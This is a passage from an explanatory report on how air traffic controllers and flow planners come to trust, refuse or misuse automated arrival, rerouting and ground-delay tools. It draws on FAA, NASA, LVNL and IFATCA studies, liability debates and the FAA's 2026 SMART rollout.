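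Controllers' first reactions to the Traffic Management Advisor depended on how they already worked. According to Meyer, controllers at facilities that were used to metering by time readily accepted its delays unless they were clearly wrong, and the resistance came from facilities that spaced arrivals by miles. A controller can see a five-mile gap on the radar, but that gap lasts a minute at 300 knots and 40 seconds at 450. To use the tool, controllers who spaced by miles had to learn a new method, which Meyer thought was arguably harder to apply but better for the traffic as a whole. He advised managers to make the case for the method separately from the tool, because controllers would otherwise blame the tool for the change. In 2002, early feedback from a metering test at the Los Angeles en-route centre was very positive. A group of controllers there had first practised in a simulator with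 some of the approach controllers who would receive their traffic.

The passive Final Approach Spacing Tool fared very differently. It received a good acceptance rating in the field trial at Dallas/Fort Worth, but by June 2002 the FAA had stopped installing it elsewhere because the technology was not mature enough, a judgement based partly on what controllers said.

The trial's design and results may help explain why the good rating did not last. The trial covered 26 traffic periods over six months, with five to seven controllers in each, so nobody used the tool full-time. Lee and colleagues also found that controllers on the west side of the facility rated the tool significantly higher than those on the east side. If acceptance varied that much within one facility, a rating from Dallas might be a poor guide to acceptance in Los Angeles.

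In Southern California, the FAA installed the tool to help with arrivals at Los Angeles International, where the airspace has some unusual features. Controllers found that in several situations it would not assign runways properly without major changes to its algorithms. They did find some of its other information useful, so the facility showed that on separate displays without the runway assignments. Controllers welcomed these extra screens, unlike the second screen in Rome, which was a burden. The difference may be that controllers can check background information when it suits them, but need to know the delay for every aircraft they handle.

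A small group of controllers helped design the tool's display or, by some accounts, designed it themselves, but their colleagues rejected it. In trying to explain this, Meyer points out that the group knew the algorithms and their goals, and was keen to see the benefits. He guesses that they put the runway in the aircraft's label because a separate list would draw attention from the traffic, and that this made a suggestion look like a decision. He would have preferred to show how many aircraft were already heading for each runway and let the controller choose, but he had not used the tool himself, and nobody seems to have tested this alternative. He also expected controllers to reject the active version, which made even more of the decisions for them.

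### From the simulator to a daily shift

People who take part in a simulation have agreed to try the tool, and researchers often tell them to use it. In the SARDA test, researchers told the controllers to follow the advisories as closely as they could. The controllers said afterwards that they had agreed with the advice about 79% of the time, so they presumably followed a good deal of advice they disagreed with. In a real tower they would be free to refuse it, and responsible for refusing anything unsafe. Rejecting an advisory takes the most work, because the controller has to check the tool's plan and then make her own. The test prevented most of those rejections, which probably made the reduction in workload look larger than it would be in a real tower. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of ignoring some advisories still needs study.

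A simulation can also make a tool look worse than it is. The controllers in Phoenix had decades of practice with the old methods and four days with the new ones. After six months, the reading and checking might take them half as long, or they might learn which advisories were not worth reading and stop looking at them. A study of a week or two cannot show which would happen.

Daily use also depends on staffing. One of the two controllers in Rossi's study said that the person who manages the arrival manager's settings is overloaded because that person is usually also the area coordinator. If nobody has time to correct the landing rate when conditions change, controllers will get poor advice from a tool that worked well in tests, where someone was assigned to update its settings.

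## Planning hours ahead with uncertain forecasts

A controller who receives a poor landing time usually finds out within minutes, but a flow manager may set a ground delay programme at dawn and not learn until late morning whether the forecast behind it was right. By then airlines may have cancelled flights and other facilities may have added restrictions, so it is hard to isolate the programme's effect. A sound plan can also end badly because of unlikely weather. A flow manager who rejects a tool's plan can later check what the weather was, but not how traffic would have flowed under that plan.

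Planners also rarely decide alone. Several facilities and the airlines discuss a large programme by conference call, so a planner who trusts a tool's advice may still fail to persuade the others to adopt it.

San Francisco has this problem on many summer mornings. Low cloud forms over the bay at night, and until it burns off, aircraft cannot land side by side on the airport's closely spaced runways, so arrivals fall from 60 an hour to 30. Shisler, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Operational Evaluation of the Ground Delay Program Parameters Selection Model (GPSM)*, explain that if planners expect the cloud to clear later than it does, flights wait at their gates unnecessarily. If planners expect it to clear earlier than it does, aircraft arrive with nowhere to land and have to circle or divert. Planners considered the second mistake worse and had tended to be cautious.

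### Why one morning says little about a tool

Suppose low cloud covers an airport and 20 flights are about to leave for it. A flow manager can hold all 20 at their gates for 30 minutes, which costs 600 minutes of delay whatever the weather does. Or she can let them go. If the cloud clears in time, they land without delay, and if it doesn't, each one circles for 30 minutes. Circling burns fuel and makes work for controllers, so count each minute in the air as three on the ground. The chance that the cloud clears in time is 80%. (The figures are invented.)

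| Choice | Cost if the cloud clears (80%) | Cost if it stays (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the flights now | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Let them leave | 0 | 1,800 | 360 |

A tool should recommend letting the flights leave whenever the chance of clearing is above two-thirds. At 80%, this advice is right, but on one morning in five it leads to 1,200 more minutes of delay than holding the flights would have. At 50%, the same advice would be wrong because it would lead to an average of 900 minutes of delay, compared with 600 for holding the flights, even though half the mornings would end with no delay.

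It takes many mornings to tell good advice from luck. On any one morning, following good advice either saves 600 minutes or loses 1,200. The average saving is 240 minutes with a standard deviation of 720, so the flow manager would need about 36 such mornings before she could expect her observed average to be two standard errors above zero.

Few people wait that long to form an opinion. If the flow manager weighed bad results as heavily as the controller did in the earlier trust example, her trust in the tool would average only 0.50, even though it made the best possible choice every morning. The 75 people in the memory experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* showed outcome bias when they adjusted their trust, which is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what anyone could have known beforehand.

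A flow manager also notices one kind of mistake more readily than the other. Twenty aircraft circling near an airport are easy to see, whereas 600 minutes of needless delay are spread across the gates of other airports.

### Two summers in San Francisco

Since 2004, San Francisco has had a specialised forecast of when the cloud will clear. It was reasonably accurate, but at first it did not reduce delays. Shisler and colleagues attribute this to planners' difficulty in turning a probability into a decision. *Forecast based decision support for San Francisco International Airport* links the first measurable reductions in delays to a 2008 change in FAA procedures that let planners use the forecast. Both explanations may be right, since a planner needs to know what an 80% chance implies for the programme and needs permission to act on it.

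Researchers then built GPSM, a tool that does a fuller version of the calculation above. It uses the errors in past forecasts, going back to 1997, to estimate how likely each clearing time is. It then searches, within limits on risk, for the start time, end time and arrival rate that give the lowest weighted total of needless ground delay and circling. Planners see the recommended programme beside a bolder and a more cautious one.

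In the summer of 2011, staff at the FAA's Command Center monitored the tool from a desk next to the planners setting the real programmes, who could not see its advice. On 47 suitable days, the tool's initial programmes would have involved 20% less delay than the real ones, with slightly less circling. The morning after each programme, the software sent a report comparing the real programme with the tool's and with the ideal one given when the cloud actually cleared. This gave people some of the feedback that planning normally lacks, although the results of the tool's plan were simulated.

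Planners were able to use the tool's advice in 2012. On 11 of the 30 suitable days, their initial programme closely matched the recommendation, and on the other 19 it differed substantially. The tool also often recommended revising a programme once daylight satellite images had improved the forecast, but planners gave those recommendations little weight on all 30 days. They mostly revised a programme only when the cloud was clearly going to stay well past the forecast time.

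On the 11 days when planners followed the tool, the initial programme imposed about 1,600 fewer minutes of delay, or 20% less, than on the other 19 days. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The days were not randomly assigned, so planners may have followed the tool when the decision was easy. That is less likely because the ideal amount of delay was similar for both groups of days, but 11 days is still a small sample for such a noisy result.

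After Shisler and colleagues adjusted for the change in forecast errors, needless delay on the 11 days in 2012 when planners followed the tool was the lowest since 2007. Without that adjustment, it was higher than in any previous year studied. Traffic in the morning rush had grown by 20%, and the cloud cleared an average of 20 minutes earlier than forecast, after three years of clearing 9 minutes later than forecast. A power cut had also disabled some of the forecast's sensors for the last six weeks of the season. The programmes on the other 19 days also used landing slots better than in earlier years, and the researchers suggest that the tool influenced planners even when they didn't follow it closely. If so, counting overrides understates the tool's effect, though other changes in 2012 could have produced the same improvement.

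Airlines generally liked the tool. Traffic managers' reactions ranged from general acceptance to dislike, and many specialists at the Command Center disliked having less freedom to set the programme. Planners put safety before reducing delay, and they did not necessarily see the savings from day to day.

The tool's introduction also went poorly. By mid-July 2012 only two days had had suitable weather, compared with nearly 17 by that date in an average year, and many users had decided that they could not rely on the tool. In *An Operational Evaluation of a Ground Delay Program (GDP) Decision Support Tool*, Cook, Provan and colleagues ask how planners could come to trust a tool that helps 99 times in 100 if their first experience of it is the one time it doesn't, but they found no clear answer.

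They had more success with a different problem, knowing when to use the tool. The forecast works for typical summer cloud, but the software still gives a clearing time when a passing weather system has caused the cloud. In 2011, staff often had to telephone a meteorologist to learn which kind of day it was, and they did not always understand the answer. In 2012, meteorologists labelled each cloudy day as high confidence, low confidence or unsuitable for the tool. They were too cautious at first but had settled into the procedure by July. Planners no longer had to interpret the weather themselves to know when the advice was likely to be poor.

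### Knowing when the advice is poor

An FAA experiment tested how much this kind of knowledge helps. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, recruited 16 people from the FAA's technical center in New Jersey who had no experience with flow management tools. In each of ten scenarios, a storm had blocked the planned route of five flights, and the participant had four minutes to choose a new route for each flight from six alternatives. Every route had a score:

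score = 8.1 × (70 − weather) + 14 × (20 − own traffic) + 9 × (20 − other traffic) + 7.4 × (20 − delay)

Weather is a severity rating, delay is in minutes, and the two traffic figures are the numbers of aircraft expected in the participant's airspace and in the neighbouring centre's. A route with a weather rating of 20, six aircraft in the participant's airspace, eight in the neighbour's and a five-minute delay scores 820. One more aircraft in the participant's airspace worsens the score about as much as two more minutes of delay.

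Participants had to select a route to see its figures, and each check took three seconds. In eight scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three and displayed their figures immediately. The reliable version's single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. The unreliable version never recommended the best route, but its single recommendation was always the second or third best of the six. Participants also had to report overloaded sectors and deal with messages. Each task required four responses in the low-workload scenarios and ten in the high-workload ones.

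All the participants knew that the tool's reliability varied. Half also learned that this was because one of its two algorithms did better with eastbound flights from San Francisco and the other with westbound flights from New York, and they kept a card that summarised the rule. The researchers had made the pattern hard for the others to guess.

Unreliable advice led to the lowest scores in the experiment when workload was high, but did little harm when workload was low, because people had time to check other routes. The extra training made no difference at low workload, but at high workload the trained group scored significantly higher. Without the tool, the two groups did equally well, so the trained group was probably not just better at the task.

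The trained group's opinions also matched the tool's performance more closely. On a ten-point scale, they rated its suggestions 7.2 when it was reliable and 4.0 when it was not. The untrained group rated them 5.5 and 4.8, and said they relied on the tool about equally in both cases. In Lee and See's terms, the training improved the resolution of trust. It may also have reduced effort. The untrained group rated the physical demands of the task at 5.6, while the trained group rated them at 2.8, perhaps because they checked fewer routes.

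It is less clear whether people relied more on the tool when they were busy. When asked at the end, they rated their likelihood of using a suggestion at 6.6 when busy and 4.8 when not. But when they rated their reliance after each flight, the average was 5.16 under high workload and 5.14 under low workload, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter. The answers at the end may reflect how people thought they behaved, or people may have relied on the tool more when busy without noticing.

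People scored better with one recommendation than with three when the tool was reliable. Woroch and colleagues conclude that an unreliable tool should offer several, but the difference in scores with the unreliable tool could easily have been due to chance.

The training described the conditions in which the tool did well, but not how often it was right. Woroch and colleagues chose this approach partly because of a laboratory study by Wiegmann, in which some people agreed with a tool about as often as they believed it was right. Knowing how often a tool is right helps only people who can also tell which advice to refuse. If a tool chooses correctly between two options 80% of the time, and a person agrees with it on a random 80% of occasions, the person will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they always agreed.

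Planning was much easier to learn in the experiment than it is at work, because after each scenario participants saw the scores of all the routes, including their own choice and the tool's recommendations. Real planners don't get such clear feedback. Participants also could not turn the tool off, so the experiment could not show whether people would abandon it. Woroch and colleagues expect that experienced planners, even when busy, will go back to solutions that have worked for them before if a tool's advice differs from those solutions or takes too many steps to use.

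### Training and first impressions

The training in that experiment mixed slides with practice on the software, but many of the FAA's courses consisted mostly of slides. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, therefore trained eight new people with only slides and screenshots and compared them with eight participants from the earlier study.

Woroch and Zingale expected the people with hands-on training to do better, but found no significant difference over the ten test scenarios. Under high workload, the slides-only group scored higher. The hands-on group did better only in the first practice scenario, and the slides-only group had caught up by the second. Even that early advantage may be due to chance, because they compared the groups on 15 practice and test scenarios without correcting for the number of comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, there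 would be about a one in four chance that at least one would show a difference this strong by luck. A real advantage would not be surprising, though, because the hands-on group had already used the software.

Woroch and Zingale suggest that a poor first attempt could put people off an optional new tool. They did not measure first impressions or later use, but their hypothesis fits the slow start in San Francisco. They recommend letting people set their own pace in training and giving them feedback on their results.

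The combined data also weaken the main result of the first experiment. The extra harm from unreliable advice under high workload was no longer statistically significant, even though half of the data came from the same people as in the first experiment. The pattern was similar, and all the scores were fairly high, ranging from 3,975 to 4,325 out of a possible 2,895 to 4,425. Unreliable advice probably does more harm under pressure than when there is time to spare, but these two studies do not show how much more.

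### Finding the decision that needs help

Planners in New York have used the Route Availability Planning Tool (RAPT) for departures since 2002. It combines storm forecasts with a model of each departure route, and colours the route red, yellow, dark green or green for departures up to 30 minutes ahead. Planners can use it to decide when to close or reopen a route.

When planners close a route, they lose evidence about whether it needed closing. In 2003, flight records showed that pilots could often fly over storms on routes that RAPT had marked red, so the developers added storm height to its calculations. If planners had closed every red route, no flights would have revealed the error. Planners can also gather evidence by sending a single flight, called a pathfinder, to test a closed route before they reopen it. They have no comparably easy way to test whether a ground delay programme is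 needed.

Observers watched planners use RAPT on 11 stormy days in 2007, at control towers, control centres and airlines. *Operational Usage of the Route Availability Planning Tool* (Robinson, DeLaura and colleagues, 2008) reports that, across all the facilities combined, RAPT led to a decision that reduced delay about once per stormy day. People more often used it to track the weather or to confirm decisions they had made with other tools. The tower at LaGuardia used it more than those at Kennedy and Newark, where the computers were badly placed or needed for other work.

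These few decisions may still have been valuable. Robinson and colleagues modelled 11 cases and estimated savings of 0.9 to 26.7 hours of delay in each. From such cases, they estimated a saving of 2,300 hours for the year. The total depends heavily on which cases they happened to examine.

The tool's advice was unstable because small details in the forecast could change a route's colour, and this seemed to limit its use. The developers made the tool steadier in 2008, but the estimated saving rose only to 2,600 hours. *Field & (Data) Stream* (Davison Reynolds, DeLaura and Robinson, 2010) describes how the team then reconsidered what it was asking planners to do. Training had encouraged planners to make the hard decision to squeeze a few extra departures through gaps in the storms. The flight records showed that much of the avoidable delay came from an easier decision, reopening routes after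 storms had passed.

DeLaura, Robinson and Underhill (2009), in *The Route Availability Planning Tool (RAPT)*, examined four stormy days in 2008. At least two flights left in 37% of half-hour periods when a route was green, 25% when it had turned green after being red, and 10% when it was red. The lower rate on routes that had just turned green suggests that planners were slow to use routes that had cleared. The figures do not show that planners were following the tool, because the same storms affected both the planners' decisions and the tool's ratings.

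In 2009 the developers added a timer that showed how long a route had been green since the last storm, and trained planners using examples of missed chances to reopen routes. The estimated saving rose to 5,600 hours. The timer, the training and the new emphasis arrived together, and storms vary from year to year, so nobody can say which of them mattered most. Planners can also learn quickly from reopening a route, because they see within minutes whether the first flights get through.

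*Strategies and Outcomes of New York Departure Reroutes* notes that even experienced planners struggle to decide when and where to reroute flights, because the weather's effects, the demand, and the responses of pilots and controllers are all uncertain. In *Developing, implementing, and evaluating a concept of operations* (Robinson, DeLaura and Underhill, 2010), the RAPT team observes that planners tend to compare a problem with earlier ones and use the information they used then. Because they didn't use a new tool on those earlier problems, they may overlook it even if they have never distrusted it.

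### Several planners and one plan

Planners also have to deal with how other people interpret a forecast. For *Human Factors Integration Challenges in the Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Environment* (2005), Nadler visited American facilities to look for problems that could arise when the FAA combined its flow tools. One forecast marked areas of possible storms in solid colour, and a survey had found that planners treated these areas as no-fly zones even where storms were likely to cover only a quarter to a half of the area. Planners sometimes sent traffic around an area simply because it was on the map. The designers had used a text box to show when confidence in a forecast was low, which people under time pressure could easily overlook.

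Planners also compare forecasts from different sources and take agreement as a sign of reliability. Nadler points out that two displays can agree because they use the same underlying data, in which case the second forecast makes planners more confident without giving them new information.

Sharing a tool between facilities can also create confusion. Nadler warns that two facilities looking at the same timeline of flights might take duplicate or incompatible actions. If the timeline shows six flights too many and each facility holds six, twelve flights wait. Developers claimed that a shared timeline would let facilities coordinate without talking, but because of this risk Nadler advises keeping the existing calls between facilities until somebody has shown that the calls are unnecessary.

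A scheduling tool can discourage planners from acting on better information. Changing the landing rate in NASA's Traffic Management Advisor could cause changes throughout the schedule, so planners took the schedule list off controllers' screens first. Nadler suggests that this trouble could lead planners to leave the rate unchanged and land fewer aircraft than they would without the tool. Planners may also be unwilling to take responsibility for an automated plan if they cannot see the information they need to check it. Nadler recommends showing the current situation and the proposed solution together, and letting facilities share the display.

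The Dutch air traffic service, LVNL, has built a tool for testing plans in advance. LVNL's technical description, *Decision Support Tool*, describes how the software uses machine learning and other methods to predict traffic, runway and sector capacity, and controllers' workload around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Supervisors and flow managers can try out different arrival limits, runway choices or weather, and compare the resulting delays before they commit to a plan. Before they had the tool, supervisors relied on experience and judgement.

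LVNL has run the tool alongside its existing systems since April 2023 and says it was "embraced from the start" by its users. This is plausible because the users helped develop it, but it is the developer's own assessment. Flow delays in Dutch airspace exceeded a million minutes in 2019, and LVNL hopes to save several per cent of such delays. At its estimate of €100 a minute, each per cent would save airlines about €1 million a year. The software also records what users do and can replay past data, so LVNL could check how often planners choose a different plan from the one that looked best in the simulation.

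Groothoff (2026), in *Decision Support Tool for Planner Controllers Operating in Multi-Airport Regions*, adapted LVNL's workload model for a planning controller who works much closer to the time of departure. The tool predicts how busy a Dutch sector will be, so that the planning controller can postpone take-offs from regional airports when the sector controller would otherwise have too much to do. In an experiment with one planning controller and five sector controllers, the tool showed potential to reduce the sector controllers' workload. Groothoff suggests that accounting for differences in aircraft performance could improve the predictions. Because only one planning controller took part, the experiment cannot show how readily others would act on such forecasts, especially since doing so gives them extra work for the sector controllers' benefit.

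## Responsibility, job satisfaction and the limits of acceptance

A planning controller who postpones a take-off on a tool's advice has to answer for the delay if the forecast was wrong. A controller who gives an instruction over the radio may have to answer for a loss of separation, even if software proposed the plan. Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, writes that liability falls mainly on the operators responsible for air traffic control and navigation.

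A controller who refuses good advice usually has much less to explain. If she lands the aircraft in order of arrival instead of putting H2 ahead of M1, some flights land a minute or two later.

### Why refusing can be reasonable for one person and costly for everyone else

Suppose a tool's advisories are good 90% of the time. Refusing a good one adds 150 seconds of delay, and following a bad one adds 600 because the controller has to rearrange several aircraft. The controller's own costs are different. Refusing a good advisory costs her 1 unit of trouble, perhaps a question from the supervisor. Following a bad one costs her 20, because she may face an investigation. (The figures are invented, and the right decision costs nothing.)

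| Choice | Average cost to the traffic | Average cost to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advisory | 10% × 600 = 60 seconds | 10% × 20 = 2 units |
| Refuse it | 90% × 150 = 135 seconds | 90% × 1 = 0.9 units |

The controller does better by refusing the advisory, even though following it would be better for the flights. Each refusal adds an average of 75 seconds of delay, so 40 refusals add 50 minutes. Following the advisory is better for the traffic once the tool is right more than 80% of the time, but it is better for the controller only once the tool is right more than about 95% of the time.

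Her caution may also be good for the traffic, because the 600-second figure leaves out safety. If bad advisories sometimes lead to a loss of separation, and the average harm from one is equivalent to more than 1,350 seconds of delay, refusing is better for everybody. A manager who counts only delay will therefore mistake some reasonable refusals for unreasonable ones.

Fear of blame can also push controllers towards following automated advice. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that controllers should not be liable when an automated system's advice on resolving a conflict causes a loss of separation. But IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) says that a controller who disregards such advice because she is sure it is wrong would almost certainly be liable if the aircraft then lost separation.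 To protect herself, a controller might therefore follow advice she doubts. Fear of blame can thus lead to misuse of a conflict tool as well as disuse of an arrival manager.

IFATCA's policy is not law, and the federation acknowledges that each state's legal system decides who is responsible. If a provider protected controllers, their incentives would change. In the example, reducing the controller's penalty for following a bad advisory from 20 units to 5 would make following advisories the better choice for her, with an expected penalty of 0.5 units against 0.9 for not following them. Reducing it to zero would leave her with no personal reason to check the advice. Protection would work better if it depended on her having made a reasonable check.

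A reasonable check is hard to define if a controller has no means of judging the advice. The *ALIAS Final Project Report*, from a SESAR project on liability, warns that automated systems may give people information they cannot question, and calls for a new allocation of liability. IFATCA wants a controller's responsibility to fall as automation increases and her ability to intervene decreases. It thinks controllers should be free not to use tools based on artificial intelligence (AI) until the question of responsibility is settled.

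The calculation shows how blame could affect reliance, but it does not measure the size of the effect. Simulations may not measure it well either, because participants do not face a real investigation if they follow bad advice. A provider that changed its rules on responsibility could compare how often staff refused the tool's advice before and after the change, preferably alongside data from a similar facility that kept the old rules.

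### The tipping point

How much a controller can fairly answer for depends on which parts of the job the tool takes over. The National Research Council separates gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a landing order, the main possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Who proposes the order | Who decides | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Tool | Controller | Controller |
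| Action after approval | Tool | Controller | Tool |
| Action unless she objects | Tool | Tool, subject to her veto | Tool |
| Full automation | Tool | Tool | Tool |

In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point" between no automation and full automation at which people begin to resist. In the first of three studies, an online survey, controllers considered two hypothetical tools that automated decision-making. Age, trust and job satisfaction together explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in their willingness to accept automation, and which of these factors mattered depended on what the tool was for.

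Knowing all three would therefore barely help a manager guess which controllers would accept a tool, reducing the typical error by only 2 to 4%. In Lee's pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, a model based on trust and self-confidence predicted use well. The results are compatible because Lee's participants had been operating the machine, while Bekier's respondents were judging tools that did not exist, so they had to base their trust on a description and on experience with other systems.

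The survey found a threshold where the tool took the decision away from the controller, between the second and third rows of the table. Controllers could apparently accept quite a capable tool as long as they still made the decision, which is consistent with most arrival managers being only advisory.

Who makes the decision may be less clear at work than in a survey. A controller who has two seconds to veto a landing sequence has little control over it. During metering, she gives every instruction herself but has to meet the tool's times unless she has a good reason not to. She might object to either kind of tool even though it formally leaves the decision to her.

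In the third study, Bekier tested people who were not controllers under various levels of automation and found the tipping point at the same level. These people had no licence or professional standing to lose, so it is less likely that resistance comes only from controllers' status or fear of liability. But they also lacked controllers' knowledge of what can go wrong, so the result doesn't show that controllers resist because of that knowledge. Many people may dislike handing over a decision while they remain involved in the task.

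Experience with automation can change how much of it people will accept. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, forty people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program and then did two exercises, one with automation and one without. Afterwards, they were less willing to accept higher levels of automation. They may have disliked having less to do, or found this particular aid clumsy. In either case, a manager who runs a trial to win people over can't assume it will make them more willing to accept further automation.

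All these results record what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they would use. Opinions can also change with use, as they did with automatic handoffs. Bekier's threshold is therefore best understood as the point where a provider should expect objections, which may or may not last.

### What controllers want to keep

Because age, trust and satisfaction explained so little, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) asked controllers more open questions in the second study, *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*. They interviewed 20 controllers at one European provider for about half an hour each. The controllers had an average of 15.4 years' experience in the job.

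The controllers most often named radar work, including detecting and resolving conflicts, as the motivating part of the job. Radar work made up 15 of their 39 answers, and another nine mentioned the challenge. Of the 24 answers about what they disliked, nine were "no traffic" and six were that they disliked nothing. A tool that removes work during a quiet shift could therefore make the job worse, even if it performs perfectly.

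The researchers sorted comments about tools into three groups. The table shows the share of answers in each.

| Question | Ease of use | Usefulness for the task | Quality, such as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they liked about current tools | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| What they disliked about current tools | 45% | 35% | 19% |
| What they would insist on in a new tool | 53% | 22% | 25% |

Bekier and colleagues suggest that controllers almost take reliability for granted. That may be because the provider had already fixed or removed its unreliable tools. Accuracy still matters to controllers, since it made up a quarter of what they would insist on in a new tool. The groups helped very little when Bekier used them in the third study to predict acceptance among people who were not controllers.

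All 20 controllers said that automation could not do the core tasks of their job better than a person. The researchers concede that their question was leading. They recommend automating routine work, such as managing flight data and standard coordination, and leaving conflict resolution to controllers. Controllers would probably resist this less, but it would not help a provider whose main problem is a poor landing order.

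Automation can also affect how much controllers work together. Aviation Today's *How increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers* (2022) describes research by Rieth, who used interviews, workshops and an online survey. According to Rieth, controllers need to feel that they are good at their job, have control over decisions and are connected to other people. The research lists less coordination as a benefit of automation. But IFATCA's 2025 paper says that exchanges between two controllers on a team help keep them motivated, and might decrease if an AI assistant replaced one of them. Whether controllers welcome having fewer phone calls may depend on how busy the shift is.

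Pybus (2022), in *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, interviewed British controllers about Time Based Separation, a tool already in service at NATS that spaces arriving aircraft by time instead of by a fixed distance. An aircraft approaching at an airspeed of 150 knots takes 103 seconds to cover four nautical miles in a 10-knot headwind and 131 seconds in a 40-knot headwind. Keeping the gap at 103 seconds in the stronger wind allows the distance to shrink to about 3.1 nautical miles. On a windy day, controllers have to let aircraft closer together than a distance they have long treated as the minimum, because software has calculated that it is safe.

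Pybus found that the change challenged controllers' ideas about how to provide a safe service and affected them emotionally in ways that managers should try to understand. Pybus also stresses trust between the people who promote a technology and those who have to use it. A controller who follows the new spacing relies on the engineers and managers who approved the spacing as well as on the display. Pybus was a manager at NATS, which sponsored the research, so controllers may have been guarded or may have used the interviews to send management a message. They also had to use the system, so their accounts describe working with a change and give little evidence of whether they would have chosen it.

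### What associations and unions are asking for

IFATCA accepts AI as decision support but opposes letting it replace the controller's decision, a limit close to Bekier's tipping point. It also wants controllers to help set requirements, assess risks and validate a tool, and complains that developers often involve them only when the tool reaches a simulator. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) proposes changing a policy that automation should be designed to "enhance" job satisfaction, replacing "enhance" with "take into account". It argues that controllers already enjoy their work and that automation could easily spoil it.

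IFATCA has supported other kinds of modernisation. It signed a joint statement with air navigation providers in favour of moving Europe's systems to shared, cloud-based services, according to SESAR JU's *Transition to a New Service Delivery Model for ATM in Europe*. The statement concerns the structure of the software, so it does not commit IFATCA to automating controllers' decisions.

In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, rejects the common belief that controllers oppose all change. He says that they deal with changes nearly every week but that new tools have seldom lived up to their promises. He also complains that the industry has never decided on the controller's future role, with some plans removing controllers altogether and others teaming them with the machine. It is hard to ask controllers to accept a tool as an assistant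 when another plan describes it as their replacement.

The Air Traffic Controllers European Unions Coordination (ATCEUC) brings together 34 unions representing more than 14,000 controllers and technical staff. ATCEUC (2025) expressed strong concerns about legal responsibility, not only when AI makes decisions but also when it supports them, and called for legal safeguards, oversight and union involvement. ATCEUC (2026) called for substantial investment in both staff and new systems.

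The president of the American controllers' union, Nick Daniels, also wants investment in both. After a router malfunction in November 2026 caused radio and radar outages and a nationwide ground stop, he told Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, that controllers had landed everyone safely despite unreliable equipment and should remain the focus of the system "through their pay and their working conditions". The US government's stated position on automation is close to the associations'. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reports the transportation secretary saying that AI will assist controllers, arrive gradually and remain under human oversight.

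### Defending status or protecting safety

Controllers may resist automation because they are protecting their position. They want to keep the tasks they find most interesting, and their unions exist partly to defend jobs and pay. IFATCA's 2025 paper lists possible job losses among the effects of automation. Some scepticism is reasonable when a group whose standing depends on a skill unanimously says that no machine could do better.

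Controllers may also know things about safe work that designers overlook. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, lists over-reliance and loss of skill as known problems of automation, and notes that people are not particularly good at monitoring. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, controllers were worse at detecting the conflicts that an aid missed. A controller who refuses to become a supervisor of software therefore has evidence for her position, whatever else she stands to gain. The November outage is less direct evidence. It shows the value of people who can cope when equipment fails, but the fault was in communications, and a union president has an interest in praising his members.

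Many of the associations' demands fit both explanations. IFATCA (2025) cites a policy against licences based solely on the equipment a controller uses, on the grounds that they do not sufficiently recognise how skill and knowledge contribute to safety. Such licences could put people in charge of traffic they cannot handle when the equipment fails, and could also make controllers easier to replace. Asking controllers for their motive may not show which explanation is right, because for most of them, being the person who keeps aircraft apart is probably a large part of what gives the job its status.

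Controllers may also be cautious simply because of past experience. Svensson and Rönnberg (2022), in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, note that operators have learned to be wary of new automation. A controller who has seen three disappointing launches can doubt the fourth even if she isn't worried about her status and hasn't found a particular danger.

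Researchers could learn more by testing tools for which the two main explanations make different predictions:

| Tool | If controllers mainly defend status | If they mainly protect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the landing order, but lets controllers spot and correct a mistake in good time | They resist it | They accept it |
| Does only routine data entry, but hides its failures until late | They accept it | They resist it |

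The researchers would first have to make both tools fail in a simulator, to check that controllers can recover from one tool's failure and not the other's. Before the test, they could also ask controllers what they expect to go wrong. If the controllers who object most predict the failures best, their objections probably reflect knowledge. If they object just as strongly after seeing that they can recover safely, concern for safety is a less convincing explanation.

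Such a study would also need to let controllers use both tools for some weeks and switch either one off, because their questionnaire answers may not match what they do. A controller may criticize the landing-order tool but leave it running every evening, or praise the data-entry tool but go back to typing.

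## Putting a tool into service: the FAA's SMART system

Controllers and planners start forming an opinion of a tool before they can use it. They have no results of their own to go by, so they rely on what managers tell them, what they can learn about how the tool works, and what they hear from colleagues. An air traffic service can influence this early opinion by consulting them, training them, letting them try the tool, and telling them how the trial went.

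Consultation gives designers information that written procedures leave out. It can also build trust, because a planner who has seen the designers fix a problem she raised has reason to expect them to fix the next one. But her colleagues may not come to share that trust. When a small group of controllers helped design the display of the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, other controllers still rejected it.

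In training, people can learn where a tool is weak before they have to use it on a busy evening. The FAA's rerouting experiments suggest that knowing this helps people judge its advice. In a trial, planners can compare the tool's advice with their own decisions before anyone relies on it. Flow managers also need someone to estimate afterwards how the tool's plan would have turned out.

The earlier example shows why a controller's initial trust matters. When her trust started at 0.50, she needed three good schedules before it exceeded her self-confidence of 0.60. If a sudden launch left her starting at 0.30, she would need six, and she might never see them if she wasn't using the tool. If an enthusiastic launch raised her starting trust to 0.65, she would use the tool at once, but one bad schedule would then lower her trust to 0.39.

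### What SMART does

In September 2026, the FAA began using a new flow tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART). The tool predicts where too many flights will want the same airspace or runway and recommends changes before those flights take off. The FAA's fact sheet of the same name states that the goal is to have no delays at the start of the day.

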